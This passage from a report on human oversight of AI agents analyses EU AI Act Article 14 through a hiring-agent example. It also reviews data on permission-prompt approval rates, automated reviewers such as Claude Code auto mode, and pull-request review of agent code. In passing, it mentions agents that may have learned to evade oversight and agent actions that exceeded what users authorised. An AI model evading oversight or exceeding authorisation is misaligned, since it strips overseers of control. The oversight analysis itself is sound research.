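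Fink warns, in an analysis of Article 14 cited by Nannini and colleagues, that the overseer may become a "liability sponge", someone held responsible for failures they could not realistically have prevented. If the hiring agent wrongly rejects everyone with a foreign diploma, the only human name in the file is the recruiter's. The manager who allowed 20 minutes for the task and the company that sold the agent can both point to the recruiter's signature. The company may also have tested its product less thoroughly because it expected a person to check the results. Fink says that employers and developers must not use a human in the loop as an excuse to reduce other safeguards.

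This argument is stronger as a description of how organisations behave than as an interpretation of the Act. Human oversight is only one of the Act's requirements, so a recruiter's signature doesn't release the software company from the others. But the signature can determine who gets blamed at work. Baum and colleagues offer a partial remedy by separating the duty to explain what happened from blame. The person who set the agent's limits would owe an explanation even if they had done everything right, but would deserve blame only if they could neither justify nor excuse what happened. The provider would have to answer if its agent broke those limits. But this is a moral theory, and an employment tribunal need not adopt it.

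Defenders of oversight can also reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on fairness and the AI Act, identifies three reasons for human oversight in the literature: it can reduce bias and error, it makes a natural person accountable where an AI system cannot be, and it can bring empathy and attention to individual circumstances into a decision. The last two reasons still hold if the sceptics are right that people catch few errors, but they don't help the employer much. Fink warns against making a recruiter accountable for 360 decisions they never saw, and a recruiter can't show empathy for an applicant whose file they haven't opened.

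The sceptics' evidence is more likely to influence how courts interpret the word "effectively" in Article 14, since a court cannot reject the article as a bad idea. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts checklists with empirical tests of whether oversight works. The employer might pass a checklist, since it has a trained recruiter, a written procedure and a button to reject the shortlist. It would probably fail a test with planted errors, because nobody would notice that the agent had misread an excellent applicant and left them off the shortlist.

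### Singapore's selective checkpoints

Singapore's government recommends that humans approve AI agents' work at selected points. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched a framework for AI agents at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the announcement from her ministry, MDDI, describes the framework as guidance to organisations. The framework therefore creates no duty of its own and has no authority over the meaning of EU law, but it shows what one government considers responsible.

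The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which developed the framework, recommends that organisations define significant checkpoints at which an agent needs human approval, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also recommends that they regularly audit human oversight to check that it remains effective. IMDA justifies both recommendations by citing the growing danger of automation bias as agents become more capable.

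This combines the better parts of the other arguments. A few well-chosen approvals should cause less fatigue than hundreds of prompts, and they happen before any damage is done. The audits address some of Green's criticism, because the organisation would have to look for evidence that its approvers do their job.

The weak point is the choice of checkpoints. A standard rejection is among the most routine emails an employer sends, so a product designer might well leave it off a list of high-stakes actions, even though it may be the most important message the applicant receives that month. Article 14 is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so in the EU the designer would have to consider the stakes for the applicant.

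### Can an automated reviewer count?

If people can't keep up with an agent, another model could check its work. Some coding agents already use an automated reviewer instead of asking the user for permission. An employer could have a second model read all 360 rejections in a few minutes.

That would not satisfy Article 14 by itself. The European Commission's consolidated text requires that "natural persons" can effectively oversee the system, and the five abilities in paragraph 4 also belong to natural persons. Wojdyło holds that oversight requires human awareness, so machines may help the overseer, for example by supplying information about what the system is doing, but can't replace the overseer's own understanding of it.

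There is still a reasonable case for giving automated reviewers a large supporting role. Paragraph 3 lets providers build oversight measures into the system. Nannini and colleagues think that agents need external constraints, because an agent may have learned during training to evade oversight and may ignore an instruction not to. A reviewer that can block an email before the agent sends it would be such a constraint. It could also sort the 360 rejections and pass the 30 most doubtful to the recruiter.

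The legal status of the other 330 is harder to determine. A person would oversee them only by knowing how the reviewer selects cases and occasionally checking that it selects well. Wojdyło's reading would probably allow this if the employer could still reverse the rejections, but not if the rejections were final, because a person would then have to see each one. An automated reviewer can therefore reduce the number of cases a person reads, but how far the law allows this again depends on whether the decisions can be reversed.

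The reviewer must also be good at finding the agent's mistakes. Bauer's model includes a factor for how much the system that produces the work and the system that verifies it rely on the same AI model, since they may then make the same errors. If both systems undervalue foreign diplomas, the verifying system will approve the resulting rejections and the recruiter will never see them.

### The hiring agent under Article 14(4)

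Article 14 binds the provider, so the test is what the product enables people to do. Assume that this agent always emails its rejections as soon as it has finished scoring and shows the recruiter only the shortlist. Paragraph 4 lists five abilities:

- Understanding and monitoring the system: the recruiter cannot notice the most serious mistakes. If the agent reads scanned CVs badly and gives them low scores, those applicants are among the 360, and the shortlist looks perfectly normal. Spending another hour on it would not help.
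- Awareness of automation bias: a warning on the screen might satisfy the wording. But the recruiter sees only candidates whom the agent has already endorsed, and has 30 seconds to find a reason to disagree.
- Interpreting the output: the recruiter may understand the scores of the 40 people on the list, if the product explains them. To understand the cut-off, they would also need to know why the fortieth person is on the list and the forty-first is not.
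- Disregarding, overriding or reversing the output: the recruiter can remove people from the shortlist. They can't add a wrongly rejected applicant whom they don't know about, and that applicant has already received the email.
- Intervening or stopping: the agent may have a working stop button, but by the time the recruiter arrives there is nothing left to stop. The recruiter could still prevent it from handling the next vacancy.

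The arrangement provides some oversight of the shortlist and almost none of the rejections. The Act classifies recruitment as high-risk, and the agent's most harmful mistakes are all among the rejections, which nobody sees. Both points count against the argument an employer might make, that the arrangement is proportionate because each applicant loses only one opportunity among many. Even on Wojdyło's more permissive reading, someone would have to look at some of the rejections or at statistics about them.

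The employer could argue that it was free not to use the agent for this vacancy at all, since Article 14(4)(d) mentions a decision not to use the system. But the provision refers to "any particular situation". If each application counts as a situation, nobody had the chance to make that decision for the 360 applications.

The result would be different if the product could hold emails but the employer had switched this function off. The provider might then have complied with Article 14, and the question would be whether the employer had followed the instructions for use, as Article 26 requires.

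### Holding the emails and sampling the rejections

In a better version, the agent drafts the 360 rejections but cannot send them. The recruiter reads a random 60 of the applications the agent would reject, before seeing its scores, and then reads the 40 on the shortlist. At three minutes per application, this takes five hours, which still saves the employer 15 hours compared with reading all 400.

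The recruiter now has a chance to discover that the agent misreads scanned CVs, because the sample will probably include some. Judging the sampled applications before seeing their scores also reduces automation bias more than a warning could. Examples from both sides of the cut-off will make the scores easier to interpret. Because no emails have gone out, the recruiter can still move a rejected applicant to the shortlist, and stopping the agent leaves it in a safe state.

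Checking a random sample will usually uncover a common fault but will often miss a rare one. If the agent has wrongly rejected 18 of the 360 people, or 5%, a random sample of 60 would contain three of them on average, and the chance that it contains none is only about 3%. If the agent has wrongly rejected just four people, the sample would miss all of them almost half the time.

These figures also assume that the recruiter recognises every mistake they read. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding none of the 18 rises from about 3% to about 20%. A larger sample would help, as would more time per application or a recruiter who knows the field better.

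The employer also has to decide beforehand what happens when the recruiter finds a mistake. Moving one applicant to the shortlist helps that person but not others affected by the same mistake. A sensible rule might be that two mistakes of the same kind stop all 360 emails until someone has found the cause. Baum and colleagues would put this sort of condition into the agenda before the agent starts. The employer should also keep a record of what the recruiter saw. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the EU discussion site Futurium, asks whether an organisation could still show six months later what information the reviewer had.

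The recruiter still hasn't read 300 of the rejected applications. Whether Article 14 permits this depends on how reversible the rejections are, and the employer can influence that. If the employer keeps the position open for two weeks after sending the emails and promises that a person will read any application on request, rejected applicants have a real chance of getting back on the list, so reviewing a sample is easier to defend. If the employer fills the position the next day, each rejection is final in practice, and the argument for having a person look at all 360 beforehand is much stronger.

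The redesign would not solve the problem under data protection law, because carefully reviewing 60 applications does not involve a human in the other 300 decisions. For those, the employer would need to rely on one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR or have someone consider them properly. An agent could therefore meet the AI Act's oversight requirements while the employer using it breaks the GDPR.

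### The facts in dispute

Much of the legal disagreement comes from different assumptions about what happens at the end of a task. Defenders of final review assume that a person actually reviews the work. If people usually approve the work without reading it, a final signature is no better than the permission prompts it replaces. The employer's 20 minutes are hypothetical, and only records of how people use agents can show whether they are typical.

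It is also disputed whether reviewers notice errors when they do look. Green's case depends heavily on evidence that they often don't, but that evidence largely concerns algorithms that produce a score or a recommendation. A long piece of finished work could be easier or harder to check. Wojdyło's reading and Singapore's use of checkpoints both require overseers who understand what they see. Experiments can measure how often reviewers catch errors, although the rate for code may be a poor guide to the rate for job applications.

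The third question is whether anyone can still undo an error after a reviewer notices it. This depends more on the task than on the reviewer. A developer can reject a pull request without any harm, whereas the recruiter has perhaps two weeks to correct a rejection, and a payment to a fraudster may become unrecoverable within minutes.

A final review prevents harm only if the reviewer actually examines the faulty result, notices the error and can still undo it. For example, if reviewers examined 80% of an agent's faulty results, noticed the error in half of those and could still undo half of the errors they noticed, they would correct 20% of the errors. These percentages are made up, and the real ones will differ between products and workplaces.

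## Product logs of what users approve, reject and interrupt

Anthropic and Amazon report that users of their coding agents approve about 97% of permission prompts. Many users have also set their agent to ask less often or not at all. But Claude Code users reject more than a third of the plans the agent proposes, and experienced users interrupt it more often than beginners do.

It is harder to say whether this is effective oversight, because a log shows what a user clicked but not whether they had read the request.

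### From approving each step to interrupting

For its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic used two sets of data from late 2025 and early 2026. One was Claude Code sessions, which the company can follow from start to finish. The other was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its public API, which customers use to build Anthropic's models into their own software. Anthropic could see the context of each API call but could not link the calls into whole tasks. To protect privacy, it had a Claude model classify the underlying data, for example by how complex a task was and whether a person was involved, and its researchers did not read the data themselves.

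At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% among users with 750 sessions.

Interruptions also became more common with experience. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it.

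Anthropic concludes that users change how they supervise. Users who approve each action rarely need to interrupt because they can refuse the next one, while those who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong. On this reading, users move from being in the loop to being on the loop, and keep some control.

The rise in interruptions fits that explanation but is fairly weak evidence for it. Claude also sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, which is clearly supervision. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14%, the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

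The experienced users may also have trusted the coding agent more from the start. Anthropic counted only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared had averaged about five a day, and people who use an agent that heavily may differ from lighter users.

Most turns leave little time to interrupt, since the median lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns are harder to monitor live because few people will watch a screen for that long. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

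### Less human involvement in harder tasks

In the API sample, Claude detected some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of those on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who give an agent more freedom.

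Both percentages are upper limits. When Anthropic's researchers checked Claude's classifications, it was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Text written by a person can appear in the data even though that person isn't directing the agent. So at least a third of the tool calls on complex tasks probably had no human involvement visible in the API data.

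"Some form of involvement" is also a much lower standard than the legal ones. A person who typed the first instruction and then left might count as involved, although they could not have noticed or corrected a mistake.

Only 0.8% of all the tool calls appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer. The share of tasks with an irreversible result could be higher, because an agent may open dozens of files before it sends one email.

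### Stanford's record of coding sessions

The main independent evidence comes from *SWE-chat*, a Stanford University study by Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026). They collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs. They looked separately at the Claude Code sessions to compare their results with Anthropic's.

Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for beginners. They pushed back far more often after a turn ended. After about 46% of prompts, their next message corrected the agent, rejected its result or reported a failure. Pushback was just as common in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that developers kept.

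These developers therefore made most of their corrections after the agent had acted. This is encouraging for final sign-off because it suggests that people look at results and object to them. But the median turn in these sessions lasted about 20 seconds, so the developer usually had a small piece of work to judge and still remembered asking for it, which is easier than reviewing several hours of work at once.

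Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In the Stanford data, however, Baumann and colleagues found that the agent asked in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it.

Differences between the two groups of users may explain some of the gap. The Stanford sample consists of early adopters who work on public projects and volunteered their logs, and they may be unusually careful or critical. The product also changed during 2026. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the Claude Code documentation, says that auto mode, the setting with an automated reviewer, encourages the agent to keep working without clarifying questions. If many of the Stanford sessions used auto mode, the agent would have asked fewer questions. Auto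 mode would then remove two occasions for a person to step in: the permission prompt and some of the agent's own questions.

### Users approve commands but reject plans

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%, so the share of refusals had fallen from 7% to 3%. Anthropic doesn't give the number of prompts or the dates behind either figure. Both the models and the users changed in between, so growing carelessness is only one possible reason for the fall.

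Amazon found almost the same rate for its coding agent Kiro. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, analysed one week of interactive sessions in Kiro's command-line version. Permission prompts preceded 15.8% of tool calls, and users approved 97.1% of the prompts. Out of 1,000 tool calls, users saw about 158 prompts and refused about 5.

Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but thinks an approval rate this high suggests that many users approve by reflex. Its best argument is that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, 13 times the rate for permission prompts, so they are willing to refuse.

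Part of that difference comes from what users are asked to approve rather than how much attention they pay. In Claude Code, a user who wants any change to a plan can choose to keep planning and tell the agent what to change. That may count as a rejection even if the plan was safe and the user only preferred another approach. Users have much less to disagree with when the agent asks to run the project's tests.

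Still, the comparison suggests that people will probably exercise more judgement if an organisation asks them to make a few substantial decisions rather than many small ones. A plan describes a whole piece of work in terms of its purpose, which the user knows better than the agent does, whereas a permission prompt often shows only a command.

### Standing permissions

A user who is tired of prompts can write a standing rule that lets the agent take a type of action without further approval. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

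Many of these rules were very broad. Anthropic writes that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow programs that can run almost any code, which it considers practically equivalent. It does not make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. In Kiro, 13.4% of sessions started with every tool trusted.

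A narrow standing permission can be a sensible way to oversee an agent in advance. A developer who lets an agent run the online shop's tests without asking has approved a known action with limited effects. A developer who allows any command can't make the same judgement, because they don't know what the agent will later do.

In a regulated task, a standing permission could remove the human decision. Suppose the recruiter's hiring agent asks before sending its first rejection email, and the recruiter clicks "don't ask again". The agent then sends the other 359 without asking. The log contains one approval, but no person considered the other applicants.

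Standing permissions also make the 97% figure harder to interpret, because it covers only the prompts that users still see. It excludes people who have switched prompts off, so the remaining users may be more careful than average. Users who have allowed all routine commands see only unusual ones, and should refuse a larger share of them. It is unclear which effect is larger.

### Why a 97% approval rate doesn't prove nominal review

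Suppose an agent asks permission for 1,000 actions, of which 30 are unsafe. A perfect reviewer rejects only those 30, which gives an approval rate of 97%. A reviewer who pays no attention and rejects 30 requests at random has the same approval rate. But since only 3% of the requests are unsafe, this reviewer catches 0.9 unsafe actions on average and has about a 40% chance of catching none.

| Reviewer | Requests approved | Unsafe actions rejected | Safe actions rejected |
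|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 970 (97%) | 30 | 0 |
| Notices half the unsafe actions | 970 (97%) | 15 | 15 |
| Rejects at random | 970 (97%) | 0.9 on average | 29.1 on average |
| Approves everything | 1,000 (100%) | 0 | 0 |

The first three reviewers provide very different protection, but an organisation can't distinguish them by their approval rate alone. It would also have to know which requests were unsafe. A researcher can know this by planting a dangerous command, as Anthropic did in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, but ordinary logs don't include that information.

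An approval rate limits how accurate the review can have been. Someone who rejects 30 of 1,000 requests stops at most 30 unsafe actions. If 100 requests were unsafe, the reviewer approved at least 70 of them. If only 5 were unsafe, at least 25 of the rejected requests were safe. The number of unsafe requests is unknown and will vary with the agent and the task, but it matters as much as the approval rate.

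A very high approval rate need not come from fatigue, because automated reviewers don't get tired and can also approve nearly everything. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the automated reviewer in Cursor, a code editor, blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and approves about 96%. Claude Code's users saw different actions, so the two rates don't show who reviewed better.

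The same reasoning applies to the recruiter who confirms 196 of 200 proposed rejections. A data protection authority could treat that 98% confirmation rate as a reason to investigate, but not as proof that the review was nominal.

### Automated reviewers become the default

Anthropic responded to the approval figures by taking most of these decisions away from users. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or the organisation had chosen otherwise. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on those plans. The current documentation lists it as the starting mode on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code.

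The October change extended the automated reviewer beyond Claude Code, the product that had supplied the evidence for it. Anthropic states that the data in its August article cover only Claude Code.

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies any rules the user has set. It generally lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, and sends most other actions to a second model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, because they might sway its judgement. In the version described in March, a fast filter checked each action, then a slower step reconsidered any flagged action by reasoning about the request. If the second model blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the user gets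 permission prompts again.

Anthropic tested that version on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also let through 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. The 52 actions are a small sample, and Anthropic has changed the system since then.

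Anthropic still advises users to check high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, and does not present auto mode as a substitute for careful human review. By default, the reviewer also blocks releases to live systems and stops the agent from approving its own pull request or merging one that no human has approved. These last two rules keep final sign-off with a human, but they can't make that person read the code.

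Other companies have introduced similar features:

- Cursor has made its automated reviewer the default for new users. Only about 7% of chats in this mode involve at least one interruption for the user, according to Gomes and McPeak.
- Kiro's version is off by default. It runs routine actions, blocks those it judges unsafe and asks the user about unclear ones. In a one-week sample of Amazon's internal use, about 30% of actions went to the reviewer, which passed about 2% of those to a person. That works out at roughly 6 questions per 1,000 actions.
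- GitHub (2026) made a model-based option for Copilot generally available on 26 October. Requests that the model classifies as clearly safe go ahead, and the user decides on all others.

Kiro and Copilot thus leave unclear cases to a person. People might pay more attention to rare prompts about real doubts than to a stream of routine ones, but the published usage figures don't show whether they do.

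Permission prompts are becoming the exception for most users, so more of the checking falls to whoever reviews the result. That person may also have more to review. Anthropic says that in organisations that adopted auto mode, people who use it ship about 25% more pull requests. Teams that chose the feature early may have been more productive anyway, so it is unclear how much of the increase auto mode caused.

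### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared sessions under manual approval with sessions under auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and only from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for the severity of any harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 means harm such as deleting rows from a live database.

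Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a harmful action of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These figures come from real use, and they count against the assumption that a human approver makes an agent safer. But the percentages describe only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of all sessions its systems flagged in each mode. Suppose users ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, and manual approval would look slightly safer. If the systems flagged the same number of sessions in each mode, auto mode would look much safer.

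These flagging rates are invented, but there are reasons the real ones might differ. For instance, the safety systems may flag a session because an agent attempted something dangerous, even if the automated reviewer then blocked it. Such sessions would increase auto mode's total of flagged sessions without adding any harm, and so lower the percentage that involved harm.

Users had also chosen their own mode in May and June, before the default changed. Those who kept manual approval may have done so because they worked on live systems, where a mistake is more likely to be severe. If so, the difference partly reflects the tasks. A fair comparison would assign similar tasks to the two modes at random, or at least report the rate of harm across all sessions.

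### What the logs leave out

The most important omission from the published figures is how much attention users paid. Salerno and colleagues found that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or time pressure rather than growing trust, and the log entry is the same in each case. Response times would help a little. Cigna's records were damaging because they showed an average of 1.2 seconds per denial, whereas Anthropic and Amazon published approval rates without saying how long users took to answer. But even a quick approval can be reasonable if the developer has seen the same command ten times that day.

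Product logs also miss checks that happen elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledges that when an agent seems to work alone, a customer may review its output later in their own system. The developer of the online shop might let the agent work without approving its individual steps and then spend an hour reviewing the pull request. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that careful code reviewers were not significantly less likely to approve actions without close review. How someone answers prompts is therefore a poor guide to how they will review the finished work.

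Most of the figures come from companies with an interest in the conclusion. Anthropic and Amazon both published their approval rates while introducing an automated reviewer, and a high rate supports the case for one. Anthropic also uses its February study to advise governments against requiring a person to approve every action. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) accepts that constant confirmation requests don't lead to safe behaviour, but wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims. The approval rate is more credible because two companies arrived at 97%, but the comparison of flagged sessions has no similar corroboration.

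The most important gap for the law is data on regulated work. Software development accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's API sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. The sample did include agents that retrieved patients' medical records or traded cryptocurrency, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it.

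Regulated organisations may also use different settings. In organisations that have configured Claude Code for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, sessions still start with manual approval by default. Their staff might read prompts more carefully than the average developer because patients' data are at stake, or they might also approve 97% of them. The same uncertainty applies to recruiters, and the published figures don't include how often a recruiter overrules a hiring agent.

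## How finished agent work is reviewed

In popular public projects, developers accept most of the pull requests that coding agents open, though for four of five leading agents the acceptance rate is lower than for people. Developers accept agents' changes several times faster than people's, and often the only person who comments is the one who started the agent. Studies disagree about whether the accepted code later needs more repairs than human-written code.

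Pull requests are the best-recorded form of final sign-off, because GitHub stores who approved which version and when. Most coding agents fall outside Article 14, so these records can't show whether anyone complies with it. They do show how people respond to finished agent work that they are free to refuse, but, like product logs, they don't show whether anyone read it. Interviews can reveal why developers read some changes and skip others, but not how often.

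### Acceptance rates in the AIDev dataset

Much of the research uses AIDev, a public dataset of 932,791 pull requests from five coding agents, according to *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026). Most studies use a selection of 33,596 from 2,807 projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks). Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, compared this selection with 4,027 human pull requests from 810 of the same projects. All of these pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025.

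| Author | Pull requests | Accepted | Followed by a reversal within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 10.5% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 12.5% |
| Humans | 4,027 | 76% | 11.5% |

The acceptance rate for all agents is 71%, close to the human rate. Codex accounts for almost two-thirds of the agents' pull requests, and without it the rate falls to 51%, so an average for AI agents depends heavily on which products are in the sample.

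*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises earlier comparisons, which also found that agents' pull requests were accepted less often than people's in the same popular projects. One compared Claude Code's pull requests with ones the same developers wrote themselves in the same projects, and the agent's were still accepted less often. This makes it less likely that the gap exists only because less trusted developers use agents.

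A low acceptance rate doesn't prove that reviewers are strict. In a hand-checked sample of rejected agent pull requests, most had failed because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or the build or tests failed. Another study found that most rejected agent pull requests had no comment attached to a particular line of code.

AIDev also does not distinguish agents that worked alone from agents that a developer directed, as *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) points out. A developer may have spent an hour correcting an agent before the pull request existed, and the pull request would not show that work.

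### Who reviews agents' pull requests

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined who reviewed the 33,596 agent pull requests, accepted or not. It found no recorded review for 61%. Only automated reviewers commented on another 23%, and at least one person took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

In projects for which the researchers had both agent-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones. In the other projects, about 74% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review. Missing review therefore seems to depend on the project at least as much as on whether an agent wrote the code.

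The figures may also understate how much work people looked at, because Duma and colleagues counted pull requests without comments as unreviewed, although a maintainer may have read and accepted some of them silently. By contrast, *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports that, of 11,048 closed agent pull requests in projects with at least 500 stars, 61% were successful and only 11% had no human comment. That sample excludes less popular projects and pull requests that were still open, and the paper appears to count any human comment.

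About 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. An instruction can still follow from careful reading, and the category that Duma and colleagues call human review includes comments that say only "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

More recent data suggest that projects have become less willing to accept agents' work without review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked only accepted pull requests in public projects that use agents. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' accepted pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the rate for human-written pull requests, which held steady at about 14%.

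The person who started the agent does much of this review. The next table shows averages across projects for the whole period, so its first row is higher than the recent figures.

| People who took part in the review | Agents' accepted pull requests | Humans' accepted pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who started the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
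| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether agents' work gets more independent review than human work depends on how one classifies a developer who starts an agent and then reviews its pull request. If the agent is considered the author, that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of agents' pull requests had independent review, compared with 48% of human ones. If the agent is considered a tool, the developer was reviewing their own work, and the agents' share drops to 25.4%. Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible.

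For oversight, the second reading seems safer in projects that want a second opinion, and GitHub follows it by not counting the requester's approval. The developer who asked for the discount-code fix wants it finished and may share the misunderstanding that caused the agent's mistake. But they can still oversee the work effectively, because they didn't write the code, know what they asked for, and are free to reject it.

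### Faster acceptance and fewer objections

In May 2025, the median accepted agent pull request was open for about 20 minutes, according to Agarwal and colleagues. By early 2026, the median was two to three hours. Human pull requests also slowed, from about five hours to eight. Half of the agents' pull requests received no review comments, compared with 38% of the human ones.

Speed is weak evidence of a careless review, because the measured time includes waiting for the review to start, and a developer who is at their desk when the agent finishes can start at once. The size of the change doesn't seem to explain the gap in time between agent and human pull requests, at least in AIDev, where the typical agent pull request is somewhat larger than the typical human one.

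In contrast, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, reports that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Both findings could be true, since a project may accept many agent changes without discussion and need several rounds of review for the ones it does discuss.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used AIDev to track how individual reviewers changed over time. It followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, covering 11,429 reviews between January and July 2025. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the share that ended in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The average number of inline comments fell 22%, from 1.01 in reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in their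 latest tenth.

In the same projects, approval of human pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient towards everyone. The agents' changes hadn't become smaller either. Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload fits best, which would be a form of approval fatigue. They reason that if reviewers had merely learned to trust the agents, they would have approved more often but inspected the code just as closely.

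That argument depends on comments being a measure of inspection. If the agents improved during those seven months, reviewers would have found fewer faults and commented less, however carefully they read. Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality and accept that they can't rule this out. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), again found rising approval, but it didn't find the decline in the language of comments that its authors had expected rubber-stamping to cause.

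The trend among reviewers is compatible with the increase in human review that Agarwal and colleagues found, because more pull requests can get human review while each review becomes less critical. The two periods also overlap by only about three months.

### Reversals and repairs after acceptance

If reviewers were missing many more faults in agents' work than in human work, projects would likely have to reverse or repair agents' work more often. Kraishan did not find that agents' work was generally reversed more often. Codex's work was reversed about half as often as human work and Devin's was reversed more often than human work, while the differences for the other three agents were small enough to be due to chance.

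These rates are rough. Kraishan counted a pull request as reversed if someone later changed its most-edited file and described the change as a revert, but that revert may have undone different work. Developers also choose which tasks to give to which agent, and Codex may do well because people give it simple, well-defined jobs.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Later commits (saved sets of changes) altered or removed agents' lines at about the same overall rate as human lines, but the rate of corrective changes, such as bug fixes, was 46% higher for agents' code. Another comparison, mentioned in *Will It Survive?* (2026), also found that agents' pull requests were more likely to need a fix within 30 days.

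The 46% figure depends on knowing why someone changed a line. Xia and Miller inferred this mostly from keywords in the commit message and used a language model for unclear cases. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) applied the same design to 854,139 lines from 215 AIDev projects. It confirmed that the overall rates were similar, but whether agents' code needed more corrections depended on how commits were classified. Keyword rules alone agreed poorly with human judgement, while language models agreed with people about as well as two people agree with each other.

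Rahman and colleagues also ran 88 versions of the basic comparison. Code from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly Copilot, tended to stay unchanged for longer than human code. For Devin, which works more independently, 15 of 22 versions suggested that developers changed its code sooner than human code, but only three still did once the analysis accounted for similarities between lines from the same project. Long survival doesn't prove that code is good, since people may leave it alone because nobody uses it.

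Xia and Miller found that each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of changes a project accepts without review was associated with about 6% more maintenance of agents' code. This is consistent with reviewers catching some faults but doesn't prove it, because projects that skip review may also be careless in other ways.

Acceptance alone is a poor guide to the quality of an agent's work. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran an automated code checker on 1,210 accepted bug fixes written by agents. The fixes introduced many new maintainability problems and a smaller number of new bugs, which were often severe. The study covered only agents' fixes, so it doesn't show that human fixes are better.

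### Approvals that an agent submitted

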